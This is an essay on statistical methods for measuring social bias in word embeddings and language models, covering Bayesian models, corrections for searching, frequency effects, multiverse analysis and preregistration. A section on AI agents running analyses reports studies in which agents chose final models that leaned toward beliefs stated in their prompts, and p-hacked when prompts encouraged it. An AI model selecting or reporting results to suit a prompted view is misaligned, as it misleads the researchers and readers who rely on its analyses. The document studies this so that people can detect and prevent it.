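In place of WEAT, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a Bayesian model, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. The model gives each group word four average distances: to its own group's stereotype (a), to other groups' stereotypes (d), to human control words (h) and to neutral ones (n). Each measured distance is a random draw around the relevant average:

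distance ~ Normal(μ, σ), where μ is a, d, h or n for that group word

The model is hierarchical, so the a values for all the group words come from one shared distribution, and so do the d, h and n values. The estimates for a word with little data therefore also draw on data from the other words. The prior for each overall average has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, wide enough to allow almost any possible distance. For each average, the model gives an interval that holds 89% of the probability. If the embedding contains the stereotype, a should be lower than the other three averages and, most importantly, lower than d.

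| Word lists | Embedding | Estimated distances |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Google News, GloVe, Reddit | Own stereotype no closer than other groups' stereotypes |
| Race | Google News, GloVe | Own stereotype no closer than other groups' stereotypes |
| Race | Reddit | Both kinds of stereotype closer than both kinds of control word, with no clear difference between the stereotypes |
| Gender | Google News, GloVe | Own and opposite stereotypes about equally close, and much closer than neutral words; in GloVe, no closer than human words |
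| Gender | Reddit | Both kinds of stereotype at about 0.6 and both kinds of control word at about 0.9, with no clear difference between the stereotypes |

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that lists this short usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias. They make a partial exception for gender, where some individual words in Google News and Reddit show noticeable differences, although a few words in Reddit lie slightly closer to the opposite stereotype.

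The control words are an improvement, but the model may well miss associations that exist. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judge differences by whether intervals overlap, which they admit is crude. When two independent 89% intervals of equal width just touch, the difference between the two estimates has a p-value of about 0.02, so intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. An interval for a − d would be more informative.

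The model also lacks an advantage of WEAT. WEAT compares "nurse" with both "she" and "he", so anything that brings "nurse" close to every word for a person cancels out. The model instead pools all distances of one kind, so differences between attribute words stay in the data as noise.

The method may have low sensitivity. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak tried the model on flowers, insects, and pleasant and unpleasant words. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) describes the link between flowers and pleasantness as one of the most robust findings in research on implicit associations. In the model's estimates, the expected words were only somewhat closer, and barely closer than neutral ones. Either the association is small when measured in cosines, or the method is poor at detecting real associations. A study that reports no bias should include a positive control like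 this one, an association that everyone expects to find.

The choice of control words matters too. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak picked theirs by intuition. Their neutral list includes "despicable", "damned" and "militias", and their human list includes "door", "storage" and "deaths". It would be safer to draw control words at random from those that match the stereotype words in frequency and part of speech.

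Even imperfect control words can expose side effects of debiasing. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak examined the Reddit embedding after Manzini and colleagues' method had removed its religious bias, and found that all four averages had moved to roughly where the neutral words used to be. The human control words had also moved, although they needed no correction, and the pattern for "muslim" was unchanged. Neither problem is visible in the average score, which improved.

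### Correcting for a search

A permutation test on the best of several results is misleading because it compares a result chosen for being the best with shuffled results that were not chosen that way. A researcher can correct this by rerunning the whole search on each shuffled dataset, including the choice of the best example, and comparing the best real result with the best result from each shuffle.

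Suppose a researcher uses five gender pairs to test whether arts words lean more towards women than science words do. The invented scores below show how far each word leans towards the female word in each pair, in hundredths, with the column's average subtracted.

| Word | mother–father | she–he | her–his | herself–himself | gal–guy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poetry | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| dance | 3 | −3 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
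| novel | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| drama | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| physics | −1 | −4 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| chemistry | −2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| astronomy | −3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| geology | −4 | −2 | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| **Total for arts words** | 10 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

The researcher reports the result for mother–father. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight words "arts", and only the real labelling gives the mother–father column a total of 10, so the ordinary p-value is 1/70, or 0.014.

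Applying each of the 70 labellings to all five columns and keeping its highest total corrects for the search. Three labellings reach 10, including the real one. The second has poetry, novel, chemistry and astronomy as its arts words and reaches 10 in she–he, her–his and herself–himself. The third has dance, novel, physics and geology as its arts words and reaches 10 in gal–guy. The corrected p-value is therefore 3/70, or 0.043.

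The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Here it gives 5/70, or 0.071, which is no longer significant. It treats the three pronoun pairs as separate chances of a false alarm, although they rank the words so similarly that a labelling that produces a false alarm with one pair does so with all three. Bonferroni overcorrects more when tests overlap more, and the tests in an embedding search overlap a great deal.

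A false-discovery-rate correction suits a researcher who wants to publish a list of biased words and can accept that about 5% of the list will be false alarms. The usual procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts everything up to that point. For 327 occupations, Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.00015 for each one. If 40 occupations have p-values of 0.006 or less, the false-discovery-rate procedure accepts all 40, and about two are likely to be false alarms. In the example with five gender pairs, it accepts none, because 0.014 is above 0.05 × 1/5 and the other four p-values are all above 0.2.

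All three corrections depend on the researcher describing the search honestly. If they would also have published a strong link between women and science, totals of −10 count too, and the search-wide p-value doubles to 0.086.

Analogy queries have no target labels to shuffle, but a researcher can replace the gender pair. They repeat the entire search with 199 other word pairs that resemble she–he in frequency and in the cosine between the two words, choosing the best example by the same rule each time. If the best she–he example scores among the top ten of the 200 best examples, the p-value is at most 0.05.

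### Decoy pairs for human judges

A program cannot reproduce the choices of a person who scrolls through results until something looks sexist, so a study that relies on human judgement needs judges who do not know where each word pair came from. The researcher generates one set of pairs from she–he and another of the same size from base pairs unrelated to gender, mixes the two sets, and presents every pair to the judges as a possible she–he analogy. The pairs in the second set are decoys, which show how often judges see a stereotype where the embedding supplied no gender signal. If judges call 19% of the real pairs stereotyped and 6% of the decoys, the researcher should report the excess of 13 percentage points. Those two rates come from Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose crowd workers judged pairs generated before and after the removal of gender bias. The pairs generated after the removal served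 as a rough set of decoys.

Other decoys can show what the judges are reacting to. Reversing a pair, so that "nurse–surgeon" becomes "surgeon–nurse", tests whether they pay attention to direction. Swapping partners between pairs, for example to give "sewing–football" and "volleyball–carpentry", tests whether a single word like "sewing" is enough for them to apply the label.

Decoys have to be plausible, since judges would soon learn to dismiss pairs like "glottal–hamburger". To test the difference between real and decoy pairs, the researcher should shuffle the "real" and "decoy" labels across pairs rather than across individual votes, because votes on the same pair are not independent.

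### Word frequency

Control words and attribute words should match in frequency because frequency alone can change a cosine. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved this for an idealized embedding that reproduces its training statistics perfectly. They call a word w unbiased between x and y if its dot products with them are equal, w · x = w · y. But the cosine also divides by the lengths of x and y, and a vector's squared length rises with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Suppose both dot products are 3, w has length 3, and x and y have lengths 4 and 5 because y is more common. The cosines are then 0.25 and 0.20, so w appears biased towards x although it is unbiased by their definition. Unless the dot products are zero, the cosines are equal only when x and y are equally frequent.

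Subtracting one target list from the other may not remove the error, because the error is larger for words that lie close to both x and y. Job titles are probably closer to both "man" and "woman" than minerals are, so the two lists would shift by different amounts. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that common gender pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies in most texts, but this may not hold for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

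Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested for the problem by putting all the words of English Wikipedia in random order, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its context. In an embedding trained on this text, no pair of words should be more similar than any other. But common words were similar to one another in all three training programs they tried, and similarity still depended on frequency across 78 combinations of settings.

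They then returned to the normal text and deleted random sentences containing "he", which cut its count from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 and finally 10,000. "She" stayed at over 3 million. The deletions changed only how often "he" appears, not how writers use it, yet the measured gender bias of thousands of words changed. In GloVe, when "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned further towards "she" than "hostess" did. In FastText, another training program, words in every frequency group leaned female on average.

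These drastic cuts take "he" from about three times as common as "she" in the full text to over 300 times rarer in the smallest version. Pronouns would hardly ever differ that much, but surnames easily could. Valentini and colleagues found similar distortions for african–european and rich–poor, so the problem is not limited to gender. A researcher who has the training text can use a shuffled copy to measure how much frequency contributes. Otherwise, the practical option is to match the word lists by frequency and report the frequencies.

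The overall shape of an embedding can also affect significance. In many embeddings, the vectors all point partly in the same direction, which raises the cosines between unrelated words. Ono and colleagues removed this shared direction with whitening, a transformation that gives the vectors the same spread in every direction, and reran Caliskan and colleagues' ten tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance at the 0.05 level and 10 gained it.

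Five of the seven models compute a word's vector from its sentence, but whitening also changed the results for the other two, which are ordinary embeddings. Three results were no longer significant in Google News, including the link between men and science, and one in GloVe, a test of racial bias whose effect size fell from 0.95 to 0.24. However, whitening is optional, and it did not clearly improve how well cosines in Google News match human ratings of similarity, so there is no strong reason to replace the original Google News results with the whitened ones.

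### Uncertain vectors and neighbour ranks

The permutation test also treats each word's vector as exact, although it is estimated from a limited amount of text. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) introduces GloVe-V, a method that gives each vector a margin of error. GloVe chooses a word's vector so that its products with the vectors of surrounding words match the logarithms of how often the words occur together. If we treat the surrounding words' vectors as known, this is a weighted regression with one data point per surrounding word, and the standard regression formula gives the variance of the word's vector. Rare words have fewer data points and therefore wider margins of error.

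Vallebueno and colleagues trained GloVe on American texts from 1900 to 1999 and ranked healthcare occupations by their cosine with "doctor". They found no statistically significant differences among the top three occupations, or among those ranked fourth to tenth. The difference between "surgeon" and "dentist", for example, had a p-value of 0.10. A different sample of similar text could therefore easily have changed the answer to an analogy query. When the top candidates can't be statistically separated, the researcher should report them as tied.

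The same margins apply to WEAT. The effect size linking men with careers and women with family was clearly larger than the one for mathematics and the arts (p < 0.001), but not clearly larger than the one for science and the arts (p = 0.11). The margins also let researchers keep rare words they would otherwise drop. In the same texts, Asian surnames seemed more closely linked to words such as "devious" and "bizarre" when the calculation used only the most common surnames. Those included the names of historical figures, such as Mao, who do not represent everyone with an Asian surname.

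GloVe-V works only for GloVe and requires the original co-occurrence counts. It can handle a word only if the number of distinct words that appear near it in the text is greater than the number of dimensions in its vector. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, 36% of words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors, and 96% did with 50-dimensional vectors. GloVe-V also probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats the surrounding words' vectors as exact.

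A rougher check uses only the counts. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, studies pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. When both words are far more common separately than together, the variance of the estimate is about 1 divided by the number of times they occur together. Ten joint occurrences give a standard error of 0.32, so the true ratio could plausibly be half the estimate or nearly double it. A thousand give a standard error of 0.03. Fan also tried to extend the formula to the vectors that word2vec produces, but on real text those vectors departed systematically from the theory. Researchers can therefore use the rule to spot an association that rests on a handful of sentences, but not to calculate a margin of error for a cosine.

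## Running every defensible version of the analysis

A permutation test and a margin of error each apply to a single analysis, so neither can show what the result would have been with woman–man instead of she–he. The direct way to find out is to run both versions, along with every other combination of choices a sensible researcher could have made, and publish all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method as multiverse analysis. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) added a standard chart and a significance test.

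### How it works

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps. The researcher lists the decisions that could have gone another way, finds legitimate alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs all the rest.

One example from Linde and colleagues is a study which found that news outlets cover China more in countries with a larger volume of import trade with China. Linde and colleagues varied the search terms (2 options), the number of matches an article needed (2), the smallest outlet to include (2), the measure of trade (3), the statistical model (2) and the model's starting assumptions (3), which gives 144 versions of the analysis. Every version that finished running gave a positive estimate, and about two thirds of the estimates were larger than the original. Linde and colleagues also marked on the chart the few versions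 that froze before producing an estimate.

The chart is called a specification curve. Its upper half plots every estimate in order of size, with its margin of error. Its lower half has a row for each option, with a mark beneath each estimate that used that option. If the marks for one option bunch together at one end, that option is shifting the result in that direction.

The curve shows the spread of results, but because the versions are related, chance alone could push many of them to the same side. To test for this, the researcher reruns every version on shuffled data, as when correcting for a search, and checks how often the shuffled results favour one side as strongly as the real ones do.

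### 120 scores for one profession

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an embedding links a profession with women or with men. Combining Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten base pairs with three measures (the projection, RIPA and the neighbourhood measure) and four forms of the word (singular, plural, capitalized and all capitals) gives 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 scores. In the invented results below, each cell shows how many of the four word forms lean female.

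| Base pair | Projection | RIPA | Neighbourhood | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she–he | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| her–his | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| herself–himself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mary–John | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| daughter–son | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| mother–father | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| girl–boy | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| gal–guy | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| female–male | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| woman–man | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
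| **Total** | 21 | 22 | 21 | 64 |

Of the 120 scores, 64 (53%) lean female and 56 lean male. Anyone who published just one score could report either direction and describe the method truthfully. Results from real embeddings can be about as divided. Zhang and colleagues' ten pairs all gave the same direction for only about a quarter of professions.

The next step is to find which choice most affects the sign. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) uses a simple measure that also works here. It takes the share of results on one side for each option and subtracts the lowest share from the highest. Suppose 27 of the 30 plural scores lean female, compared with 16 for the singular, 11 for the capitalized form and 10 for all capitals.

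| Choice | Lowest share leaning female | Highest share leaning female | Spread | Typical spread from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base pair | 8% (her–his) | 100% (woman–man) | 92 points | 44 points |
| Word form | 33% (all capitals) | 90% (plural) | 57 points | 19 points |
| Measure | 52.5% (projection, neighbourhood) | 55% (RIPA) | 2.5 points | 13 points |

The last column is there because a choice with many options splits the scores into small groups, which differ more by luck. It is only a rough guide, since related scores are not independent. Even so, the base pair and the word form clearly matter, while the choice of measure hardly affects the overall share.

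With the three pronoun pairs, only 7 of 36 scores lean female, while with woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male, 41 of 48 do. The overall figure of 53% could wrongly suggest that the profession is neutral. The researcher should report that the answer depends on which words stand for gender, and could then check whether the pronouns and the nouns appear in different kinds of text.

Counting signs also treats a score of 0.001 like a score of 0.2, so the report should include the scores. The three measures have different units, so each needs its own curve of 40 scores. Running the same 120 versions on control words also helps. If an ordinary word such as "gravel" also gets 53%, the profession's share is unremarkable.

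### Which versions belong in the set

The share of scores that lean female depends on which word pairs the researcher includes. Her–his and herself–himself nearly duplicate she–he, and without them 61 of the remaining 96 scores (64%) lean female. The female–male pair did little better than chance at identifying the sex of animals in Zhang and colleagues' test, and dropping only that pair leaves 53 of 108 scores (49%) leaning female. Either removal is reasonable, so a researcher who has already seen the table can pick the one that gives the result they want. The set of pairs therefore has to be final before anyone computes a score.

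In 2021, Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad proposed a rule that Linde and colleagues adopt. Options belong in the same multiverse if they are equally good ways of answering the same question. If one option is clearly better, the researcher should drop the worse one. If nobody can tell which is better, each gets its own analysis. By this rule, she–he and her–his can share a multiverse, but female–male probably should not be in it. The neighbourhood measure needs its own multiverse because it scores a word by its neighbours rather than by its own position.

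Including poor options can make a sound result look fragile. Linde and colleagues cite a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion combinations, which Katrin Auspurg criticized because most were inferior models that obscured the valid ones. Adding nearly identical versions can also make a fragile result look solid. Someone who wanted our profession to look reliably female could use woman–man with the 100 nearest neighbours, then with 101, 102 and so on, and report that hundreds of versions agree.

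Poor versions can be included by accident, as another of Linde and colleagues' re-analyses shows. The original study found that schoolchildren with similar levels of helpful behaviour were more likely to spend time together. Only 47 of 324 versions gave a statistically significant result in that direction. These were 41 of the 162 that measured similarity as the original did, and 6 of the 162 that squared the differences. Linde and colleagues reasonably call the finding sensitive to the analysis. But the original combined 12 classrooms, while the automatic quality checks in the new versions left between 3 and 12. Results were less often significant when fewer classrooms remained, so many of the other 277 results may reflect lost data more than a doubtful finding. An embedding study has the same problem when some word forms are missing from the vocabulary, so it should report how many words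 each version used.

Even experts can find it hard to say which options are equally good. In a third re-analysis, with 960 versions, Linde and colleagues had to decide which programs could reasonably label the personality traits that German politicians express in their speeches. The original team had used the program with the highest accuracy on a test set. Under a strict reading of the rule, excluding every less accurate program would leave almost nothing to compare. Linde and colleagues kept the others, arguing that an accuracy score does not show whether a program makes more mistakes on some parties than on others. They accept that readers may object to this reasoning, which readers can do only because the paper states it.

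### Small decisions in tests of language models

The embeddings discussed so far give each word one fixed vector. Contextual language models such as BERT compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the rest of the sentence. To run a WEAT on such a model, a researcher must also choose which sentences to put the words in and which of the model's vectors to use.

*Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) compares four ways of measuring bias on eight bias tests and five models. It varies whether names or general terms represent a group, whether the sentences are bland templates ("This is ...") or Reddit comments, whether the vector represents the word or the whole sentence, and whether the score uses cosines or the model's word probabilities. It does not test every combination of these choices, so it is a partial multiverse analysis.

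Two of the methods use the same templates and differ only in whether they take the vector for the word or for the sentence. One test checks whether stereotypes about African American women lie closer to their names than to the names of European American men. In BERT, this test gave an effect size of 1.49 with word vectors and −0.53 with sentence vectors. Across all eight tests, the two methods' scores had a correlation of −0.44 in BERT and 0.84 in ELMo, an older model. Eight tests are too few to show that the methods truly disagree in BERT, but the results don't suggest that they measure the same thing there.

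Even a small edit to a word list could reverse a result. One method's inventors had shortened "fried-chicken" to "chicken" and made similar cuts to other compound words. When Husse and Spitz restored the full words, one GPT-2 score changed from −0.19 to 0.48 and another from −0.14 to 0.30. They think the compound words explain the change. Other decisions hardly mattered. For example, when a model split a long word into pieces, it made no visible difference whether they used the first piece, the last piece or the average.

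Some of the disagreement in earlier papers came from a coding error. The code that May and colleagues wrote for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* retrieved vectors for characters instead of words when run on ELMo, and a second team built on that code. With the error fixed, the score linking men with careers and women with family rose from −0.38 to 1.38 in the first team's method and from −0.10 to 1.41 in the second's. A multiverse built on the faulty code would have repeated the error in every analysis that used ELMo and made the wrong answer look robust. Husse and Spitz found that results agreed better across papers once they had corrected such errors.

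Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, that many bias metrics for contextual models are incompatible with each other and depend heavily on the choice of templates, seed words and vector.

### Varying the prompt and the readout

Researchers usually test chat models by asking them questions, so how they word the questions is another choice. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), Gan, Dong and Li gave eight models 200 statements that link a social group with a trait. They used 401 prompt templates that varied the task, the role given to the model, the point of view, the tone and the wording, and collected 641,600 responses.

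In a separate test, they asked whether each model agreed with each statement, in five wordings with the same meaning. For 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once. Wording did not cause all of these changes, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. On a smaller set of statements, an average of 10.5% of answers changed across three wordings, and 6.3% changed across three runs of an identical prompt. Wording therefore added about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1 to 7.5. Without the repeated runs, a reader would have attributed the full 10.5% to wording.

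The task format affected which models looked less biased. Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, modelled on well-known bias tests. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once, so a company could often choose a format in which its model looked less biased than a given rival's.

Gan and colleagues also compared two readouts, or ways of scoring a response. Each model had to choose an answer and explain it. One readout was whether the model chose the stereotyped answer, and the other was whether its explanation endorsed the stereotype, as judged by a panel of three of the eight models under test. The two readouts disagreed in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. In nearly all of these, the model chose the stereotyped answer but its explanation did not endorse the stereotype. Gan and colleagues treat neither readout as the truth. A model that has to choose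 between two answers may pick the stereotyped one without agreeing with it, and the judges matched human coders on only 76% of a deliberately difficult sample of explanations.

A full multiverse can take a lot of computation, and *BiAxisBias* offers an alternative that takes less. Gan and colleagues used the average score over 360 templates as their reference, then tried to estimate it from 200 responses per model. The estimate was off by 10.6 points on average when all 200 came from one template, and by 1.9 points when they drew the 200 at random from the whole set. Some of this advantage is built in, because the reference is an average over the whole set. Still, a researcher who cannot run every version can run a random sample of them and get close to the full average. Sampling is less useful for finding which choice drives the result, because some options may appear only a few times.

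### Choosing a model to label the data

Many researchers now have a language model label texts, for example as sexist or not, and then run statistics on the labels. This adds two more choices, the model and the prompt, before the statistical analysis starts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often these choices lead to a false conclusion.

The study ran each of 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts, which produced 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, it compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the conclusion from human labels.

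| False conclusion | Hypotheses where at least one combination of model and prompt produced it | Average rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference that the human labels do not show | 94.4% | 26% |
| Missing a difference that the human labels show | 98.1% | 32% |
| Finding a significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% | 4% |

The middle column describes a researcher who tries every version and reports whichever one suits them. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowers the column's first two figures to about 70% and 68%, so requiring a good model gives only partial protection. The last column describes an honest researcher who uses GPT-4o with one of the prompts. Random labels produced a false difference only 8% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-4o's labels. The model's mistakes must therefore fall unevenly across the groups being compared, because evenly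 spread mistakes would weaken a difference instead of creating one.

These rates somewhat overstate the problem. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as false if its p-value crosses the 0.05 threshold when the one from human labels does not, so p-values of 0.06 and 0.04 count as a contradiction although the results are nearly the same. False differences were most common in such borderline cases, where the rate came close to 70%, but errors remained frequent far from the threshold. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Increasing model size alone helped only a little. The overall error rate was 37% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 32% for one with 70 billion.

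Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. Reporting every result shows whether the conclusion depends on the labelling model, but detecting a mistake that all the models share requires some human labels. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced the rate of false differences to about 10%, although such a small sample will miss many real ones.

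### When AI agents run the analyses

AI agents can now write analysis code, run it and report the result, so it takes much less work to search for a version of the analysis that gives the answer someone wants. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They instructed every agent to analyze the data rigorously, and included a short statement of pro-immigration beliefs in half of the agents' instructions and of anti-immigration beliefs in the other half. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

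The two groups of AI agents reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, in the direction of their assigned beliefs. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same question. The two groups' results were almost identical in the first round, diverged as the search continued, and diverged further when each agent chose its final model. A gap of 0.008 remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Another AI system reviewed the methodology of 160 reports on this and three other questions and passed 137 of them, so a reader who saw only the final report would seldom find anything wrong with it.

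*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a weaker effect of belief. In nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible in the prompt made only a modest difference. Prompts that openly encouraged p-hacking raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points compared with prompts that called it implausible. The amount of searching may explain why the two studies differ. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models before choosing one, and beliefs made little difference in their first round.

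The same agents can map the whole set of versions cheaply. Miao and colleagues did this for about $100 by keeping every model that their agents had tried on the immigration question and that passed review, 4,392 in all. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones.

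With such a map, a researcher can calculate how unusual a published result is. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" for a reported result t:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of versions at or below t) and (share of versions at or above t)

In the profession example, the most female of the 40 projection scores would have an m-value of 2 × 1/40, or 0.05. Among the human teams' published results on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if teams had picked versions at random. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. But an unusual result can also come from a better analysis that the agents did not try, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that were not in the agents' set.

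Gao and Xiao guard against poor options by dividing the work among four agents. The first lists the possible choices, the second judges them before any estimates exist, the third runs the surviving versions and the fourth checks the code. They applied this to ten published management papers for $28 to $96 each. The second agent rejected 281 of 1,857 options as invalid. For nine of the ten papers, most versions of the main result had the published sign. The share that was also statistically significant ranged from 0 to 78%, but this is a harsh standard because the second agent also chose the significance test, often a stricter one than the original team's. In five papers, the published text described the result as robust in a way that the paper's own data did not support.

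An agent asked to list the possible choices may miss some defensible ones. In an earlier trial, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock market data, and all 150 fitted a trend line. In a study of human teams working on similar questions, 58% calculated relative changes instead. The agents' choices also depended on the underlying model. Of the agents running on Claude Sonnet, 87% used one measure of market efficiency, while all of those running on Claude Opus used another. A researcher who has an agent list the options for an embedding study should therefore use models from more than one family, and add the base pairs, word lists and measures from earlier papers by hand.

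## Committing to the analysis before seeing the result

In the profession example, a researcher who has already seen the scores can choose the base pairs that give the result they prefer. Preregistration prevents this. Before computing any result, the researcher writes down the hypotheses, word lists and planned analysis, and posts them on a website that dates and preserves the document. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan to see which decisions the researcher made before seeing the results.

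### How preregistration works

The best-known sites for preregistration are the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted, and each provides a form to fill in. Neither site checks whether the plan is any good, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can keep a plan private for up to four years on OSF and indefinitely on AsPredicted. Few if any journals ask reviewers to compare a paper with its plan. Researchers may depart from the plan, provided they report each change and the reason for it.

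A registered report is stricter. A journal reviews the introduction and methods before the study begins and, if it accepts them, commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. This keeps unwelcome findings from going unpublished and prevents changes to the analysis. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. Negative results made up 56% of the main outcomes in the registered reports and 4% in the ordinary articles. Part of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for claims they already doubt.

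The difference is smaller for preregistered work in general. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison in psychology in which 64% of results were positive with preregistration and 79% without it. The median effect size was 0.16 with preregistration and 0.36 without it.

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed both practices for natural language processing (NLP), the field that produces most embedding studies. When they searched its main archive of papers, they found only four that mentioned preregistration, and only two of those teams had shared a plan of their own. They suggest that anyone running an experiment should answer these questions first:

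- What are the hypotheses and key assumptions?
- What will vary, what will the study measure, and how?
- Is there one condition (a text collection or task), or are there several?
- Which parameter settings will the study use?
- Which data will it use, why those, and how will it divide them for training and testing?
- How will the researchers analyse the results and test the hypotheses?

In a longer version, researchers also state how familiar they are with the data and how much this shaped their hypotheses. For a reproduction, they state what would count as success or failure and how large the margin of error is.

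van Miltenburg and colleagues have a separate list for error analysis, in which researchers read through a system's output and describe its mistakes. It asks which errors they expect, how they will sample the output, how many judges will read it and whether the categories are fixed. These questions would suit a study of analogies equally well. A plan that answered them for Bolukbasi and colleagues' 150 pairs would have fixed how many stereotyped pairs went into the figure.

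*TypedCSIP* (2026), a preregistered study of conflicts between Chinese laws, says preregistration is still uncommon in NLP. *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection* (2024) followed van Miltenburg and colleagues' advice and reports that the plan limited how much computing the team needed and encouraged them to publish mixed results.

### Objections and replies

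Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) responded in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue in which one invented philosopher, Socart, attacks preregistration and another, Zeny, defends it.

Socart's simplest complaint is that a researcher can file the plan after looking at the data. He imagines Hippocrates with ten wounded soldiers and two hypotheses, that compassion is in the heart and that reason is in the brain. Hippocrates examines the soldiers, finds that only the second hypothesis fits, and registers only that one. He thus presents a known result as a prediction and leaves the failed hypothesis unreported. Zeny answers that people can trick any system, that openness would still increase overall, and that filing before data collection would solve the problem.

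That reply leads to another objection, because if the plan must come before the data, each dataset can support only one preregistered study, and few NLP papers introduce new data. Zeny sees this limit as an advantage, because a field that keeps reusing the same test sets ends up fitting its methods to them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had already given a more practical answer. They accept old texts as long as the system's output is new, because the output tests the hypothesis.

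Socart also worries that preregistration could discourage discovery. He cites a study of BERT which found that what the model learns in one language transfers best to languages with similar structure. The researchers could hardly have known in advance to register structure as the dimension to test. If preregistration became a mark of prestige, supervisors might push students towards safe hypotheses. Zeny replies that exploratory work would not need a plan, and that she would welcome a shift towards confirmation. In embedding research, this shift seems a small danger because exploring takes seconds and careful confirmation is rare.

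The last of these objections concerns researchers whose prediction fails. Ann and Bob both expect one method to win, but find that a rival beats it on three datasets. Ann publishes the rival's win as though she had expected it, while Bob keeps trying datasets until his favourite wins. Socart argues that a rule against what Ann did might tempt her to do what Bob did, which is worse. Zeny would let Ann relabel her study as exploratory, and Søgaard and colleagues agree that any system should allow this. But relabelling could also bury the failed prediction. A good safeguard, suggested by one of their reviewers, is to publish the planned test in an interim report before changing course.

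Søgaard and colleagues conclude that NLP should require preregistration only where a false finding could do serious harm, as in legal or medical software. They assume that reviewers would have to approve every plan, which takes time. A researcher who voluntarily posts a short form avoids most of that delay.

### Searching a public embedding before filing the plan

van Miltenburg and colleagues' answer about old texts and new output does not work for a public embedding, because anyone can produce the output in seconds. The date on a plan proves that the plan is older than the paper. It can't prove that it is older than the first query. A researcher could try ten base pairs and then register the one with the lowest p-value as the only test.

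The problem also affects honest researchers who have never opened the embedding file. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* warns that reading earlier studies of a dataset can influence which analyses a researcher chooses. For example, anyone who studies gender in the Google News embedding has probably read about the "homemaker" result, which may affect which words they decide to test.

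In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) concludes that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones do, because nothing else limits how many versions a researcher can try. Some economists have concluded instead that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse.

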